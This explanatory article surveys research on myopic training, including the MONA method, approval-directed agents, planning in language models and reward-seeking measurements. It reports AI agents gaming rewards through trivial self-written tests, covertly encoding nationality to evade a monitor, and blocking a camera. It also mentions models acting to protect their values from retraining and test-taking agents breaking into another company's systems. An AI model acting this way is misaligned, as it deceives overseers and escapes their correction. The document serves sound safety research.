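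Two further theorems concern performance. Under the first, MONA finds the best policy if the overseer's foresight is perfect. Under the second, the agent does at least as well as an expert if the approval equals the exact value of continuing as that expert would. Suppose the expert always turns left at a junction and gets a reward of 5, but would get 7 after turning right. A MONA agent turns right instead of imitating the expert. Both theorems measure success by the reward the designers specified, and neither covers an overseer who misjudges an action's value.

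### From approval-directed agents to step-by-step training

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, proposed something similar in 2014. In his example, from Arbital's *Approval directed agents*, an agent called Arthur works for a human called Hugh. Arthur estimates how highly Hugh would rate each possible action if Hugh thought about it at length, and takes the action with the highest expected rating.

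Arthur does only what looks good to both him and Hugh, so the weaker of the two limits the quality of Arthur's decisions. In chess, he would play the moves that Hugh thinks are good, which may not be the best ones. Christiano thought Hugh could be a much better judge than he seems, because Arthur only has to predict Hugh's rating. The imagined Hugh can spend hours on a decision that Arthur makes in a fraction of a second, with help from powerful computers and many assistants.

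The main attraction is that mistakes should do less harm. An agent given a slightly wrong goal may work against its designers and hide the problem. But if Hugh rates actions carelessly, Arthur just does careless work, and Hugh will probably notice.

The overseer's ratings need to reflect how bad the other actions are, as well as which one is best. Suppose Arthur has to decide whether to drive over a bridge that has a 1% chance of collapsing, and he thinks Hugh knows whether it will hold. If Hugh gives 1 to the best action and 0 to everything else, crossing has an expected rating of 0.99 and a detour 0.01, so Arthur crosses. If Hugh instead gives 1 for a safe crossing, 0.995 for a detour and 0 for a collapse, the detour has the higher expected rating, 0.995 to 0.99, so Arthur takes it.

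A later forum post, *“Act-based approval-directed agents”, for IDA skeptics*, describes the hope that such agents would not lie to their supervisors, because the supervisors wouldn't want them to. But an agent that simply maximizes ratings would lie whenever Hugh was likely to believe the lie. Christiano addressed this by applying the same rule inside the agent, so that Arthur also chooses each step of his reasoning according to what Hugh would approve of. He considered it an open question whether anyone could build a capable agent that way without giving it goals of its own.

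MONA also drew on process supervision, in which a model gets feedback on each step of its work and not just on the result. David Lindner, who co-wrote the MONA paper, told the podcaster Filan (2025) that some people had once used the term for exactly what MONA does. The term now usually refers to training that rewards individual steps but still maximizes the sum of those rewards. An early step can then earn credit for a later reward, so the incentive for multi-step hacks remains.

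Lindner also described ordinary training on human ratings as "kind of MONA already", because it usually optimizes one chatbot reply at a time. MONA therefore doesn't protect against flattery like GPT-4o's.

### Writing the tests and then the code

In the first experiment, a language model (Gemini 1.5 Flash) solved programming problems in two steps. It first wrote ten tests, each with an input and the correct output, and a second copy of the model scored the tests for validity and correctness. The first copy then wrote a program, and its reward was the share of its own tests that the program passed, minus a small penalty for long code.

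This stands in for a future where people rely on an AI system to help evaluate its own work. The obvious hack is to write tests that are correct but far too easy.

The researchers trained ten agents with ordinary reinforcement learning and ten with MONA, on 649 problems. Both groups received the same rewards for the same steps. The only difference was that under ordinary training, the reward for the program also counted towards the step in which the agent wrote the tests. (Gemini was already good at such problems, so the prompt told it that it was a bad programmer, to leave room for improvement.)

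The ordinary agents earned higher rewards, but their programs did worse on a separate set of good tests that the agents never saw. About 500 steps into training, one of them was asked for a program that sorts a list. It wrote the same test ten times, using the already sorted list 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, and its program returned whatever list it received. The MONA agent's program called the programming language's sorting function. The cheating program was eight characters shorter, which added 0.016 to its reward at 0.002 per character. Later in training, the ordinary agents settled on repeating one test and writing programs that always returned the same value.

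The score for the tests had a weight of 0.1. To see why the two methods diverge, suppose that varied tests score 0.9 and trivial ones 0.8, and that the agent's programs pass 70% of the varied tests but all of the trivial ones.

| | Varied tests | Trivial tests |
|---|---|---|
| Reward for the tests | 0.09 | 0.08 |
| Reward for the program | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| What ordinary training counts when the agent writes the tests | 0.79 | 1.08 |
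| What MONA counts when the agent writes the tests | 0.09 | 0.08 |

MONA favours the varied tests here by only 0.01, and only because the scorer rated them slightly higher. Filan asked Lindner why the MONA agents didn't write trivial tests too, since the scorer's instructions mentioned only validity and correctness, and a trivial test can be correct. Lindner thought the scorer probably rated more thorough tests slightly higher anyway. If it had rated both kinds equally, he expected the model to keep writing reasonable tests as it did at the start, since nothing in training would push it away from them. The researchers did not run a version that rewarded correctness alone.

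The overseer does not have to recognize the hack, but it helps a great deal if the overseer finds its first step a little worse than honest work. Lindner considers this realistic, because a person who couldn't say what was wrong with ten identical tests would still find them strange. If the first step looked better than honest work, MONA would reinforce it.

The MONA agents could also cheat within the second step by writing a program that recognizes each test input and returns the stored answer. They did this occasionally, though less often than agents given ordinary training. The penalty for long code discouraged it, because a separate rule for each test makes the program longer. The researchers want this kind of trade, which replaces a hack spread over two steps with one in a single program, where people can find it.

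### Deciding on loans without knowing nationality

The second experiment concerned an agent that hides information from a monitor. The agent read an invented application for a $5,000 loan and wrote a summary for whoever would make the decision. The monitor penalized any reference to the applicant's nationality. The agent then saw only its own summary and had to accept or reject the application. It received a reward of 1 if its decision matched the label in the data and −1 if not.

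The researchers had made the data unfair on purpose. An applicant's nationality predicted the label every time, while comparing income with expenses gave the right answer 70% of the time. An agent that ignores nationality can therefore average at most

0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × (−1) = 0.4

Anything clearly above 0.4 means that the agent is using nationality.

In five training runs with each method, the MONA agents ended up close to 0.4, and the ordinary agents rose well above that. Both kept the monitor's penalty below 0.002 on a scale from 0 to 1. The ordinary agents had learned to word their summaries to convey nationality without mentioning it. To confirm this, the researchers changed only the nationality in each application. The ordinary agents' scores fell sharply, while the MONA agents' scores barely changed.

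A mistake in one experiment suggests that the monitor did not teach the ordinary agents to be secretive. The researchers got a sign wrong and rewarded the agent for referring to nationality, but it still conveyed nationality through its wording without mentioning it openly. The researchers think the model was reluctant to mention nationality before training began, and that this shaped what it learned. The experiment shows that training on a final result can produce hidden signals that a monitor misses, but it is weaker evidence that the monitor causes them.

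The researchers also tested whether this was a multi-step hack by giving the agents' summaries to an untrained copy of the model. Early in training, the copy's decisions earned about as much reward as the ordinary agent's own, so the slanted summary alone accounted for most of the effect. Later, the ordinary agent did much better than the copy because it had learned to coordinate its two steps.

MONA succeeded here partly by luck. The only feedback on the summary was the monitor's score, which didn't reward the agent for including useful facts, but the applications were short enough for the agent to repeat nearly everything relevant. Lindner expected performance to drop with long applications and short summaries, unless the overseer also judged whether the summary was complete.

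### Blocking the camera

Two steps are too few to study planning, so the third experiment used a grid world adapted from an idea Stuart Armstrong published in 2015. An agent on a four-by-four grid can push two boxes towards a hole in the bottom left corner, but the designers want it to push in only one. A camera at the other end of the bottom row points at the hole and ends the episode when it detects a box going in. The agent gets a reward of 1 for each box in the hole and loses 0.01 for every step it takes, up to a limit of 50 steps.

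If the agent pushes one box in front of the camera, it can get the other into the hole unseen and then push in the first one as well. Say that the honest route takes 8 steps and the dishonest one 20. The totals are

one box: 1 − 8 × 0.01 = 0.92

camera blocked, two boxes: 2 − 20 × 0.01 = 1.80

The reward for the second box equals the penalty for 100 steps, and an episode has only 50, so blocking the camera raises the total reward whenever the agent has time to finish. The designers' standard gives 1 point for the first box and subtracts 1 for the second, so blocking the camera to deliver both scores 0 before step penalties.

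To calculate the approval, the researchers first trained an expert that pushes in one box and leaves the other alone, then used the value of each position to that expert. If the MONA agent moves towards the honest goal, it loses 0.01 and reaches a position from which the expert would need 7 more steps, for a score of −0.01 + 0.93 = 0.92. If, say, a move towards blocking the camera leaves the expert 9 steps from the goal, it scores −0.01 + 0.91 = 0.90, so the agent takes the honest route. The second box adds nothing to either score, because the expert would never push it in. The agent would still push in a second box for the immediate reward if it found itself beside the hole with the camera blocked and the box at the edge, but it never learns to bring that situation about.

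The researchers then lengthened the agent's horizon from 1 step to 50. Rewards beyond this fixed cutoff don't count. At a horizon of 1, the agent always behaved as intended. As the horizon grew, the agent began to block the camera, first at starting positions where this took only a few steps and eventually at all of them.

They also tested a poor overseer by adding random errors to the approval. With large errors, an agent that looked only one step ahead often failed to get any box into the hole. An agent with a somewhat longer horizon could make up for the errors, and Lindner told Filan that horizons of roughly 5 to 15 steps still produced the honest behaviour. Larger errors raise the low end of this range because the agent has to do more of its own planning to complete the task. They barely change the high end because the agent still needs about as many steps to benefit from blocking the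 camera. Lindner was surprised by how little the errors mattered.

Random errors are a mild test, though, as Lindner acknowledged. They are as likely to steer the agent away from a hack as towards one. A human overseer might make the same mistake every time, and if that mistake favoured the first steps of a hack, training would reinforce them.

MONA's one-step training removes the reward for the hack, rather than just making an agent less likely to stumble on it. In a further test of this, the researchers started with an agent that always blocked the camera and trained it with MONA. The agent unlearned the habit and pushed in a single box.

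A longer horizon usually makes an agent more capable and more likely to hack, but *MONA* includes a counterexample. An agent chooses between two paths, one with rewards of 1, −10 and 100, and the other with −1, 10 and −100. If it counts one step, it takes the first path and ends up with 91. If it counts two steps, it compares −9 with 9, takes the second path and ends up with −91. If it counts all three, it takes the first path again. Because of such cases, the researchers couldn't prove any general rule about how much safety a given horizon provides. An agent with a short horizon can also take the first steps of a long hack because they look good for some other reason, and the rest of the hack may then fall within its horizon.

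A fourth setting, reported only in an appendix, gave no clear result. Two agents bid against each other in a series of auctions, and the researchers expected ordinary training to teach them to take turns winning at very low prices. The agents sometimes tried this but always went back to bidding up to their limits, as agents trained with MONA did. The evidence for MONA therefore comes from three environments, each built to contain a particular hack, and two of them are only two steps long.

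### What the overseer must not look at

In the loan experiment, the researchers tried to improve the approval by basing it on outcomes, and the agent soon began to convey nationality again. For each summary, they had an untrained copy of the model make the decision, and used the resulting reward as the approval. The agent was still learning one step at a time, so it could no longer benefit from arranging things with its later self, but it had found wording that swayed the copy.

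The approval can depend on results to a greater or lesser degree, and the researchers list six ways of producing it, roughly from the safest to the least safe:

| How the overseer produces the approval | Main weakness |
|---|---|
| Predicts whether the step would help the overseer finish the task personally | Rejects plans the overseer couldn't carry out |
| Predicts how useful the step will be if the agent carries on | Misses good plans that the overseer doesn't understand |
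| Asks a stronger predictor, such as a prediction market | The predictor may foresee a high reward without revealing that it comes from a hack |
| Finishes the task in a simulator and uses the reward | The agent may nudge the overseer into completing a hack |
| Lets the agent finish the task in a simulator | Rewards any hack that works in the simulator |
| Lets the agent finish the task in reality | Equivalent to ordinary training |

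The MONA paper uses the second method for its two language-model experiments and expects it to be the right choice in many cases. It is wary of hindsight feedback because of what made the loan agent relapse, and prefers to address flattery and other single-step hacks by giving the overseer better help.

The prediction market shows that a better forecast can make the approval less safe. Traders who noticed the hidden signal in a loan summary would expect the agent to earn a high reward, so they would bid up the price, which serves as the forecast. An overseer who saw only that price would approve of the summary, while one who couldn't predict the outcome at all would have given it no extra credit.

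### Ngo's case against myopic training

Richard Ngo criticized the general approach in a 2020 post, *Arguments against myopic training*. He mainly argued that, for any difficult task, the overseer has to judge actions by imagining their consequences and deciding how good those are. The overseer's approval then contains the same judgement about outcomes that a reward would, along with the same mistakes.

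Filan recalled an example from the post in which an AI system is writing a book. The overseer reads the first paragraph, imagines the finished book and expects it to sell well. It would, because it is clever propaganda for AI, but the overseer misses this and approves. The system earns its reward one paragraph at a time, and the result is a long manipulative plan.

Lindner agreed that such a plan could score perfectly under MONA, but doubted that training would find it. Ngo starts with a system that already has the plan and asks whether myopic training would penalize it. A system without the plan has to learn it through small changes, each of which the overseer has to prefer to honest work, and nothing pushes those changes toward a hack.

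Filan thought this depended on how much the overseer understands. The danger comes from an overseer who foresees a step's good result but not the bad method that will produce it. An overseer who foresees neither gives the step no extra credit, and one who foresees both disapproves. In his example, an AI system sets up a company, and the overseer can see that the company will pursue profit but not what it will do to get it. Lindner accepted that approving the company would amount to bringing the final reward forward, and said the researchers had no general method for avoiding this.

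Ngo also argued that myopic training wastes effort. Suppose an agent sends an email and nobody can tell yet whether it was a good idea. With ordinary training, the overseer can score the email 0 and reward the agent when a helpful reply arrives, and the training process then assigns some of the credit to the email. With myopic training, the overseer has to predict the reply.

The usual answer is that no one can wait a hundred years to score an action, so somebody has to predict its distant effects, and people are safer predictors than an agent whose aims they don't trust. Small mistakes also matter less. If an agent gets a point for every berry it collects, a plan to seize all the farmland in the country earns a very high reward. If it needs approval for each action, the overseer can object when it starts seizing land. Ngo replied that an overseer who really approved of whatever led to more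 berries would also approve of the early steps towards power. That is correct for an overseer who cares only about berries, but few people care about nothing else.

Defenders of myopic training also suggested letting the overseer watch a whole episode before rating each step. Ngo objected that if the agent had manipulated the overseer by the end, every step that led there would get a high rating. The loan experiment with the untrained copy supports him, because the hack came back once the ratings depended on a result that the agent could influence. MONA avoids this by having the overseer predict the consequences of each step, despite the drawback Ngo complained about.

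### What the method gives up

*MONA* illustrates the drawback with the best-known move in computer Go. When DeepMind's program AlphaGo played the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, its 37th move in the second game looked like a blunder to top players but turned out to be brilliant. An overseer would probably have given it a low rating, so a program trained with MONA would have had great difficulty learning it. In Go this would be a pure loss, because the rules define winning exactly and a surprising move that wins is a good move. But when the reward is only a rough guide to what people want, a surprising strategy that scores well may be a discovery or may exploit a flaw in the reward, and the overseer may be unable to tell which.

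Filan, who follows computer Go, thought Move 37 was a poor example because Lee took it seriously immediately and the commentators came to understand it. Filan thought some of the opening moves introduced by later programs were better examples. People had believed those moves were bad, and often changed their minds only after following the play for another ten moves or so. He suggested an experiment to measure how much MONA limits performance: train a Go program with MONA, using a strong amateur's judgement as the approval, and see how much better than the amateur it becomes. Lindner liked the idea and thought a graduate student could do it.

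Lindner expects that MONA could produce systems well beyond human ability, because judging an idea is easier than coming up with it. He often reads a student's research proposal and sees at once that it is excellent, though he would not have thought of it himself. He argues that an agent that learned from such judgements could become a much better researcher than its overseer. This is plausible for proposals that an expert can assess by reading them, but less so for those whose value becomes clear only after years of work, since the expert's first impression may be little better than a guess.

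In the three main experiments, MONA had no real downside. Its agents earned lower rewards than ordinary ones but did what the designers wanted, and its coding agents wrote better code. But the researchers had chosen settings where the reward was wrong. When the reward is accurate, ordinary training that works well will do at least as well as MONA and often better.

MONA's disadvantages also depend on the length of a step. Lindner gave the example of a research agent that normally works for a day before anyone evaluates the result. With MONA, it might work for an hour before the overseer judged whether its approach was sensible. He recommended the longest step in which the agent could not do anything catastrophic or irreversible. A more capable agent can do more damage in an hour, so the safe step gets shorter as agents improve, and the overseer has to judge more, smaller pieces of work. The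 researchers admit that this could be a severe limit for strongly superhuman systems, and that nobody knows how short the steps would have to be.

They therefore advised developers not to use MONA on the systems of the time. People could still detect most reward hacking and correct it before it did much harm, so better monitoring was the cheaper solution. They made an exception for cases where even rare hidden failures would be unacceptable and the monitor might miss some. They warned that ordinary training against a weak monitor is like treating an infection with a weak antibiotic, because the behavior that survives is the behavior the monitor cannot detect.

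Lindner considered realistic tests the most important next step. The team had begun with more complex tasks, but the agents of the time were too poor at them to learn anything useful from training. He expected this to be much easier by 2025. He also wanted to try MONA on reasoning models, which write out their thoughts before they answer and usually get a reward only at the end. Such a model might learn to write misleading thoughts that help it get a high reward, which would be a larger version of the loan problem.

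Heath's *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, a follow-up preprint that has not been peer reviewed, returns to the grid world, for which the original researchers had published their code. It reproduces the camera experiment and adds approval learned by a model, in place of values calculated from a perfect expert. It examines how far approval can depend on results, a question the original researchers had wanted someone to study in a realistic setting.

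## Language models trained to predict the next word

Developers first train a language model on a huge amount of existing text. At each point in a passage, the model gives a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) that might come next. Its loss at that point is −ln p, where p is the probability it gave to the token that came next.

Next-word training resembles MONA's one-step training with very small steps, since the model gets a separate score for every token. But an error on one word also changes how the model processes the words before it, so the model can still learn to prepare for words beyond the next one.

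### How later words train earlier ones

Nearly all language models are transformers. A transformer does a fixed amount of calculation at each token and keeps the intermediate results, called hidden states. At later tokens, it can use these results through a mechanism called attention. A result computed at word 5 can therefore help it predict word 21.

Training follows the same connections backwards. If the prediction made at word 20 was poor, training adjusts the calculation at word 20 and also the earlier calculations that fed into it. Let ℓⱼ be the loss at word j of a passage with n words, and θᵢ the settings the model uses at word i. (The settings are the same at every word, but treating them as separate shows where each adjustment comes from.) The adjustment to θᵢ depends on

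∂ℓᵢ/∂θᵢ + ∂ℓᵢ₊₁/∂θᵢ + … + ∂ℓₙ/∂θᵢ

The first term improves the present prediction, and the others improve later predictions by changing what the model calculates now. Within a passage, this is like training at γ = 1, because the sum has no discount factor and an error fifty words later counts as much as one on the next word.

A model can do only a limited amount of computation at each token, so it may have to predict the next word slightly less accurately to predict later words better. *How LLMs are and are not myopic* predicts that when the next word is easy to guess, models use most of their computation to prepare for later words. After "The Eiffel Tower", for example, the next word is very likely to be "is", but models already retrieve facts such as where the tower stands.

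### Three kinds of myopia

Of the three kinds of myopia that the post distinguishes, ordinary training on human text encourages only one:

| Property | Meaning | Does the training encourage it? |
|---|---|---|
| Cognitive myopia | The model does not think about the future | No |
| Value myopia | Only the accuracy of the next prediction counts | No |
| Consequence-blindness | The effects of the model's own output do not count | Yes, if people wrote the text |

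Training discourages cognitive myopia because thinking ahead often helps a model predict the next word. To predict a strong player's next chess move, for example, a model may have to work out how the opponent would reply. Training also discourages value myopia because of the extra terms in the sum above. "Value" is slightly misleading here, since the sum describes what training improves and does not show that the model cares about anything.

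Consequence-blindness arises because the training text already exists, so the model's predictions can't change it. Suppose half the passages in the training data continue with word A and half with word B. After A, the following word is always the same, but after B it could be any of eight equally likely words. A model that gives A and B 50% each has an average loss of 0.69 on the first word and 1.04 on the second. Giving A 90% would raise the loss on the first word to 1.20 without making the second word any easier to predict. The loss on the second word would stay at 1.04, because half the passages still contain B.

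The newspaper's AI could raise its score by causing a bank run, but this model cannot change the next word of a finished text. If it wrote the passage itself and were rewarded for predicting the second word, it would do best by always writing A.

In a comment on the post, Caspar Oesterheld describes a trick that this kind of training does not teach. A model has to predict the tenth Fibonacci number, 55, and then the eleventh, 89. It could make the second prediction easier by first answering 55.0000000000034, which stores the ninth number, 34, in the decimals, so that it only has to add 55 and 34. But during training the model sees the true 55 before its second prediction, whatever it answered, so the extra decimals only make its first answer worse. The model can pass information forward through its hidden states, but it gains nothing by passing it through its choice of words.

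A consequence-blind model has no incentive to gather power to make its later predictions easier, but its output can still be harmful. People seek power, so a model that predicts them well will produce text in which they do. An agent that acts on this text might carry out the power-seeking plans it describes.

The property also weakens as more training text comes from language models. A model may then be predicting text written by systems like itself, and it is unclear what a model should predict about its own behaviour.

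### Preparing for later words or reusing earlier work

Researchers can often read information about later words from a model's hidden states. The model may have computed this information specifically to help predict those later words, or the information may have also been useful for predicting the next word. Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, called the first case "pre-caching" and the second "breadcrumbs".

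To tell them apart, the researchers trained some models without the extra terms in the sum. These models could still look back at earlier hidden states, but errors on later words no longer changed how the models calculated those states. If such a myopic model does about as well as an ordinary one, breadcrumbs are enough to explain the ordinary model's performance.

They first built a task that rewards preparation. At each position, a two-layer transformer receives a random number x and a switch. It has to output x if the switch is off, and the sum of sin(10x) over the previous ten numbers if the switch is on. Calculating ten sines at once is hard for such a small network, but it can calculate one at each position and add them up when needed.

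The ordinary models prepared in advance. With the switch always on, their loss was 0.0074. The myopic models' loss was 1.26, no better than always answering zero. The ordinary models prepared even when the switch was on only 1% of the time, which left a 90% chance that a particular sine would never be needed.

Ordinary language gave a different result. Wu and colleagues trained GPT-2, a model with 124 million parameters (adjustable numbers), on passages of 64 tokens. They also trained a version that could see only the current token. The last column converts each loss into the typical probability the model gave to the correct next token:

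| Model | Loss | Typical probability |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 3.28 | 3.8% |
| Myopic | 3.40 | 3.3% |
| Sees only the current token | 5.33 | 0.5% |

The myopic model got about 94% of the benefit that the ordinary model gained from seeing earlier words. It did slightly better than the ordinary model at the start of a passage, where it could use all its capacity to predict the next word, but did worse after that.

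In another test, the researchers gave a new model the ordinary model's earlier hidden states and trained it only to predict the next word. Its loss was 3.26, 0.02 better than the ordinary model's. Preparing for later words therefore seemed to worsen the ordinary model's next-word predictions very little.

Wu and colleagues compared the two kinds of training on Pythia models of 14 million to 2.8 billion parameters and found that the gap widened with model size from 70 million parameters upwards. Earlier, janus and colleagues saw the same trend in informal tests on models of 117 million to 1.5 billion parameters, but they published no figures.

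All the Pythia models had already had ordinary training, which complicates the result. The myopic versions had to unlearn any preparation they relied on, and if larger models relied on it more, they may have needed longer to adjust than the experiment allowed. But that explanation also implies that larger models prepare more.

Wu and colleagues suggested that myopic transformers might be safer or easier to understand, because everything they calculate helps predict the next word. As with MONA, myopia reduces performance, and the reduction seems to grow with model size. Even the largest model they tested was small by today's standards.

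How far ahead a model plans depends on its training task as well as its size. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) found that what a model calculates before choosing a word can relate mainly to the next few tokens, but relates to much later tokens when the training task requires it.

### Rhymes chosen before the line begins

Poetry is a good test of planning because a rhyming line has to make sense and also end with a particular sound. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) reports evidence that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku often chooses the rhyming word before writing the line. Anthropic had guessed that Claude wrote verse mostly word by word.

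They built a more readable approximation of the model from 30 million "features", many of which stand for a recognizable idea such as Texas or rabbits. They then gave Haiku a line about someone who saw a carrot and "had to grab it". The model continued, "His hunger was like a starving rabbit."

Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model wrote any of the second line. The "rabbit" features also made "like" more probable, because a comparison is a natural way to end the line with "rabbit".

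To test whether these features mattered, the researchers changed them and let the model write the line again. When they suppressed "rabbit", the line tended to end in "habit", with different words leading up to it. When they suppressed both "rabbit" and "habit" and added a feature for "green", the model wrote towards "green" instead, although it doesn't rhyme. The changes worked only when made at the line break. In a random sample of 25 poems, adding "rabbit" or "green" made the line end with the chosen word 70% of the time.

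This is strong evidence that Haiku planned some of its lines, but the researchers found features for planned words in only about half the poems they examined. In the others, Haiku may not have planned, or the approximation may have failed to capture its plans. Haiku had also gone through further training after learning to predict text, so the experiment cannot show at which stage it learned to plan.

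In *What's the Plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) tested 23 open models of 1 to 32 billion parameters, including versions trained only to predict text. For each pair of rhymes, they calculated the average difference between the hidden states at the ends of lines with one rhyme and lines with the other. They then added this difference to the hidden state of a single token at the end of a new first line.

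In one example, the first line ended in "wing" and the model originally continued with "Soaring above where true joy will sing". After the change, it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light". The researchers also deleted the first line and the last word of the second, then asked the model to fill in the missing word. It chose the original rhyme more often than chance, so the earlier words must have been leading up to it.

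Maar and colleagues found signs of planning in every model they tested, including those trained only on text. The signs were stronger in larger models and in models further trained to follow instructions.

Two other groups used stricter criteria for planning and found less evidence of it. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, count something as planning only if an internal representation of a later word both causes the model to produce that word and shapes the words before it. In their simplest test, a model completes "Someone who handles financial records is". The model must already represent "accountant" to choose "an" over "a".

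Among Qwen-3 models of up to 14 billion parameters, only the largest reliably chose "an" where it was correct, and the two smallest always chose "a". When Hanna and Ameisen switched off the features for "accountant" and similar words, models that had answered correctly did worse. Making those features five times as strong helped models that had failed. Models of 4 and 8 billion parameters therefore had a rudimentary form of the same mechanism. In couplets, the Qwen models often identified a rhyme early, but even large ones seldom used it to shape the rest of the line.

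Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, looked for where models store a poem's upcoming rhyme. In the largest models of three families, they could read it from the hidden state at the line break. They then replaced that state with one from a poem with a different rhyme. This produced the new rhyme in up to 63% of attempts in Gemma-3-27B, but had almost no effect in Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, because those models still relied on the last word of the first line rather than the information at the line break.

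This also affects how to interpret the experiments by Maar and colleagues, who in most models could change the rhyme only at that last word. Changing the hidden state there may change the model's representation of the sound it has to match without changing any plan. Their test with the deleted first line is better evidence of planning, since it shows that the middle of the line depends on how it will end.

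Together, the experiments are strong evidence that next-word training can produce models with some foresight, but the plans are short. In Ma and Rui's poems, the rhyme came about eight tokens after the line break. Training rewards a model for predicting lines written by people who plan their rhymes, so the model doesn't need a goal that lasts beyond the poem to plan a rhyme itself.

### What models say about waiting

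Perez and colleagues at Anthropic measured models' patience more directly in *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations* (2022), by asking them multiple-choice questions that offered a smaller gain soon or a larger one later. They reported that models of the time would give up short-term gain for long-term gain. This was one of several tendencies they tested, most of which grew with model size and with the amount of training on human ratings.

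The system that learned to predict those ratings often favoured such answers even more strongly than the models it trained did. This suggests that people gave patient answers higher ratings, which is unsurprising if they prefer an assistant that sounds sensible.

Mazeika and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, went further and estimated a discount curve from choices between money now and money later. GPT-4o's choices closely fitted hyperbolic discounting, a pattern that psychologists also find in people. A reward t months away then has a weight of

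1/(1 + kt)

where k measures impatience. No single discount factor produces this curve. At k = 0.1, an agent prefers $1,000 now to $1,080 next month, but would rather have $1,080 in 61 months than $1,000 in 60. It looks impatient about next month and patient about the distant future.

The distant future matters more for power-seeking. With a constant γ below 1, a permanent income has a finite value, so some prices are too high. Under hyperbolic discounting, the total weight on future income grows without limit the longer the income lasts, so an agent that really had these values would eventually find almost any permanent source of power worth acquiring, even if it refused to wait a month for an extra $80.

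But answers about money are weak evidence that a model has such values. The model never receives the money, and its training text includes a lot of advice about saving. When it chooses the larger, later sum, it may be predicting what a prudent person would say or answering as the helpful character its developers trained it to play.

A model's statements about itself can also be wrong. Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to add 36 and 59 and explain how it did so. It said it added the ones and carried the 1, but its features showed that one pathway estimated the rough size of the sum while another worked out the last digit. Since a model can misdescribe how it did a sum, its account of how much it values what happens next year deserves little trust.

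Stated preferences are still useful for predicting what a model will tell a user who asks whether to save or spend, and for checking whether further training has changed its answers. To learn whether the model gives up reward for later gain, researchers need to put it in a situation where its actions have delayed effects, as in the button test.

### From single replies to long tasks

Reinforcement learning removes the consequence-blindness that comes from predicting finished text, because the model now writes the text itself and its reward depends on what its words lead to. If a rater scores a whole reply, training credits the opening words for a good ending. The reply is a single step in the conversation, but it may contain hundreds of tokens, and the model can learn to choose each one for its effect on those that follow.

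With agents, this applies to a whole task rather than a single reply. Suppose an agent has to repair a large program and gets a reward only if the finished program works. Early on, it writes a list of the files it has checked. The list earns no reward directly, but if it helps the agent succeed, training reinforces making such lists. The same process can reinforce weakening a test or obtaining a password that the agent does not yet need.

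In the first section's example, an agent could give up 2 units of reward to gain 0.5 at every later step. Without discounting, this trade increased its total reward only if more than four steps remained. With hundreds of steps left, the gain is large. Longer tasks therefore make both useful preparation and power-seeking more rewarding.

AI agents can now complete much longer tasks. METR, an organization that tests AI agents, measures a task's length by how long it would take a skilled person. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026), it estimated that an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview could complete tasks of at least 16 hours about half the time. METR considers its measurements unreliable above that length because it has too few suitable tasks. The estimate measures how much work an agent can do, and an agent could in principle complete a 16-hour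 task while caring only about its next action.

Companies have a commercial reason to keep lengthening the tasks their AI agents do. A customer who gets one reply at a time still has to plan the work, check each part and decide what to ask next. An agent that delivers a finished program or report saves much of that labour, so its developer can charge more. A company that restricted its agents to short tasks for safety would risk losing customers to a competitor.

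However long an episode is, training rewards an agent only for what happens before it ends, but the agent may still develop goals that extend further. In experiments, some models have already acted to protect their values from later training. A model that cared only about its current reply would ordinarily have no reason to do that.

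## Test-taking agents that broke into outside systems in 2026

A beyond-episode goal is a goal about what happens after the current episode. An agent without one may want only a high score in its current episode. It might cheat on its task, but it has no reason to behave well for months in order to seize power later, so it seems safer than an agent with a beyond-episode goal. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a test broke into another company's systems, apparently to get better scores.

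*Scheming AIs*, a report by the philosopher Carlsmith, examines whether AI systems might fake good behaviour during training to gain power. He thinks models are more likely to develop goals that extend beyond a training episode when developers train them for long-term aims, using either long episodes or short ones designed to make a model work towards distant results.

Commercial demand is one reason to train AI systems to consider effects beyond the training episode, but even ordinary safety training requires it. For example, a chatbot should refuse to help build a bomb that will go off in ten years, even though its training covers only short conversations.

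### Whether short horizons are enough for useful work

Carlsmith thinks much of the research needed to make AI safe doesn't require agents with long-term goals. An agent can look for bugs, run a short experiment or draft a paper while people and other AI systems check its work. People can think about the long-term effects themselves.

He extends the argument to tasks that people could not manage alone. Suppose someone wants to make a billion dollars by the end of next year, legally and ethically, and can recognize a good next step but cannot think of one. An AI that cares only about the reward for its current suggestion does best by suggesting good steps, which together may earn the billion. If the AI learns to fool the person instead, it will probably produce a plan that looks good but fails, rather than a plan for taking over.

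The example assumes that the AI is not powerful enough to seize control of the process that rewards it. Carlsmith accepts other reasons for doubt. People may be unable to check an AI's work on the hardest tasks, and developers may be unable to control which goals an agent develops. A powerful short-sighted agent may be easy to turn into a dangerous far-sighted one. Agents with long-term goals may also work better, and he thinks developers might well build them anyway.

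### Measuring whether a model follows its grader

Højmark and colleagues, from OpenAI and Apollo Research, tested whether training makes models seek reward, that is, choose actions because of what they believe their grader will reward. In one example, they asked a model for a random odd number, but a stray note in the prompt indicated that a grader rewarded even ones, and the model answered 4.

A model can also act on such beliefs without mentioning them, so reading its reasoning is an unreliable way to measure reward-seeking. The researchers therefore changed the beliefs. They trained one copy of a model on invented articles and textbooks in which the grader prefers one programming style and another authority, such as the user or OpenAI's leadership, prefers the opposite style. A second copy learned the reverse. If the first copy uses the first style in a share a of its programs, and the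 second copy uses that same style in a share b, then

grader gap = a − b

A model that always follows the grader has a gap of 100 percentage points. One that always follows the other authority has a gap of −100, and one that ignores both has a gap of 0. The two authorities must conflict because a model given only the grader's preferred style might use it for the user's sake, having inferred that the user liked it too.

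The researchers applied this to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in a training run meant to improve capability, with no safety training. The grader gap grew during training. When the documents set two other authorities against each other, the gap stayed close to zero.

They also tested honesty with a task in which the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a tool that it needed to finish the work. Whether the late version kept its promise depended heavily on whether it believed the grader rewarded honesty or completion. This belief affected the early version much less. A task that tempted the model to falsify reports to a regulator gave the same result.

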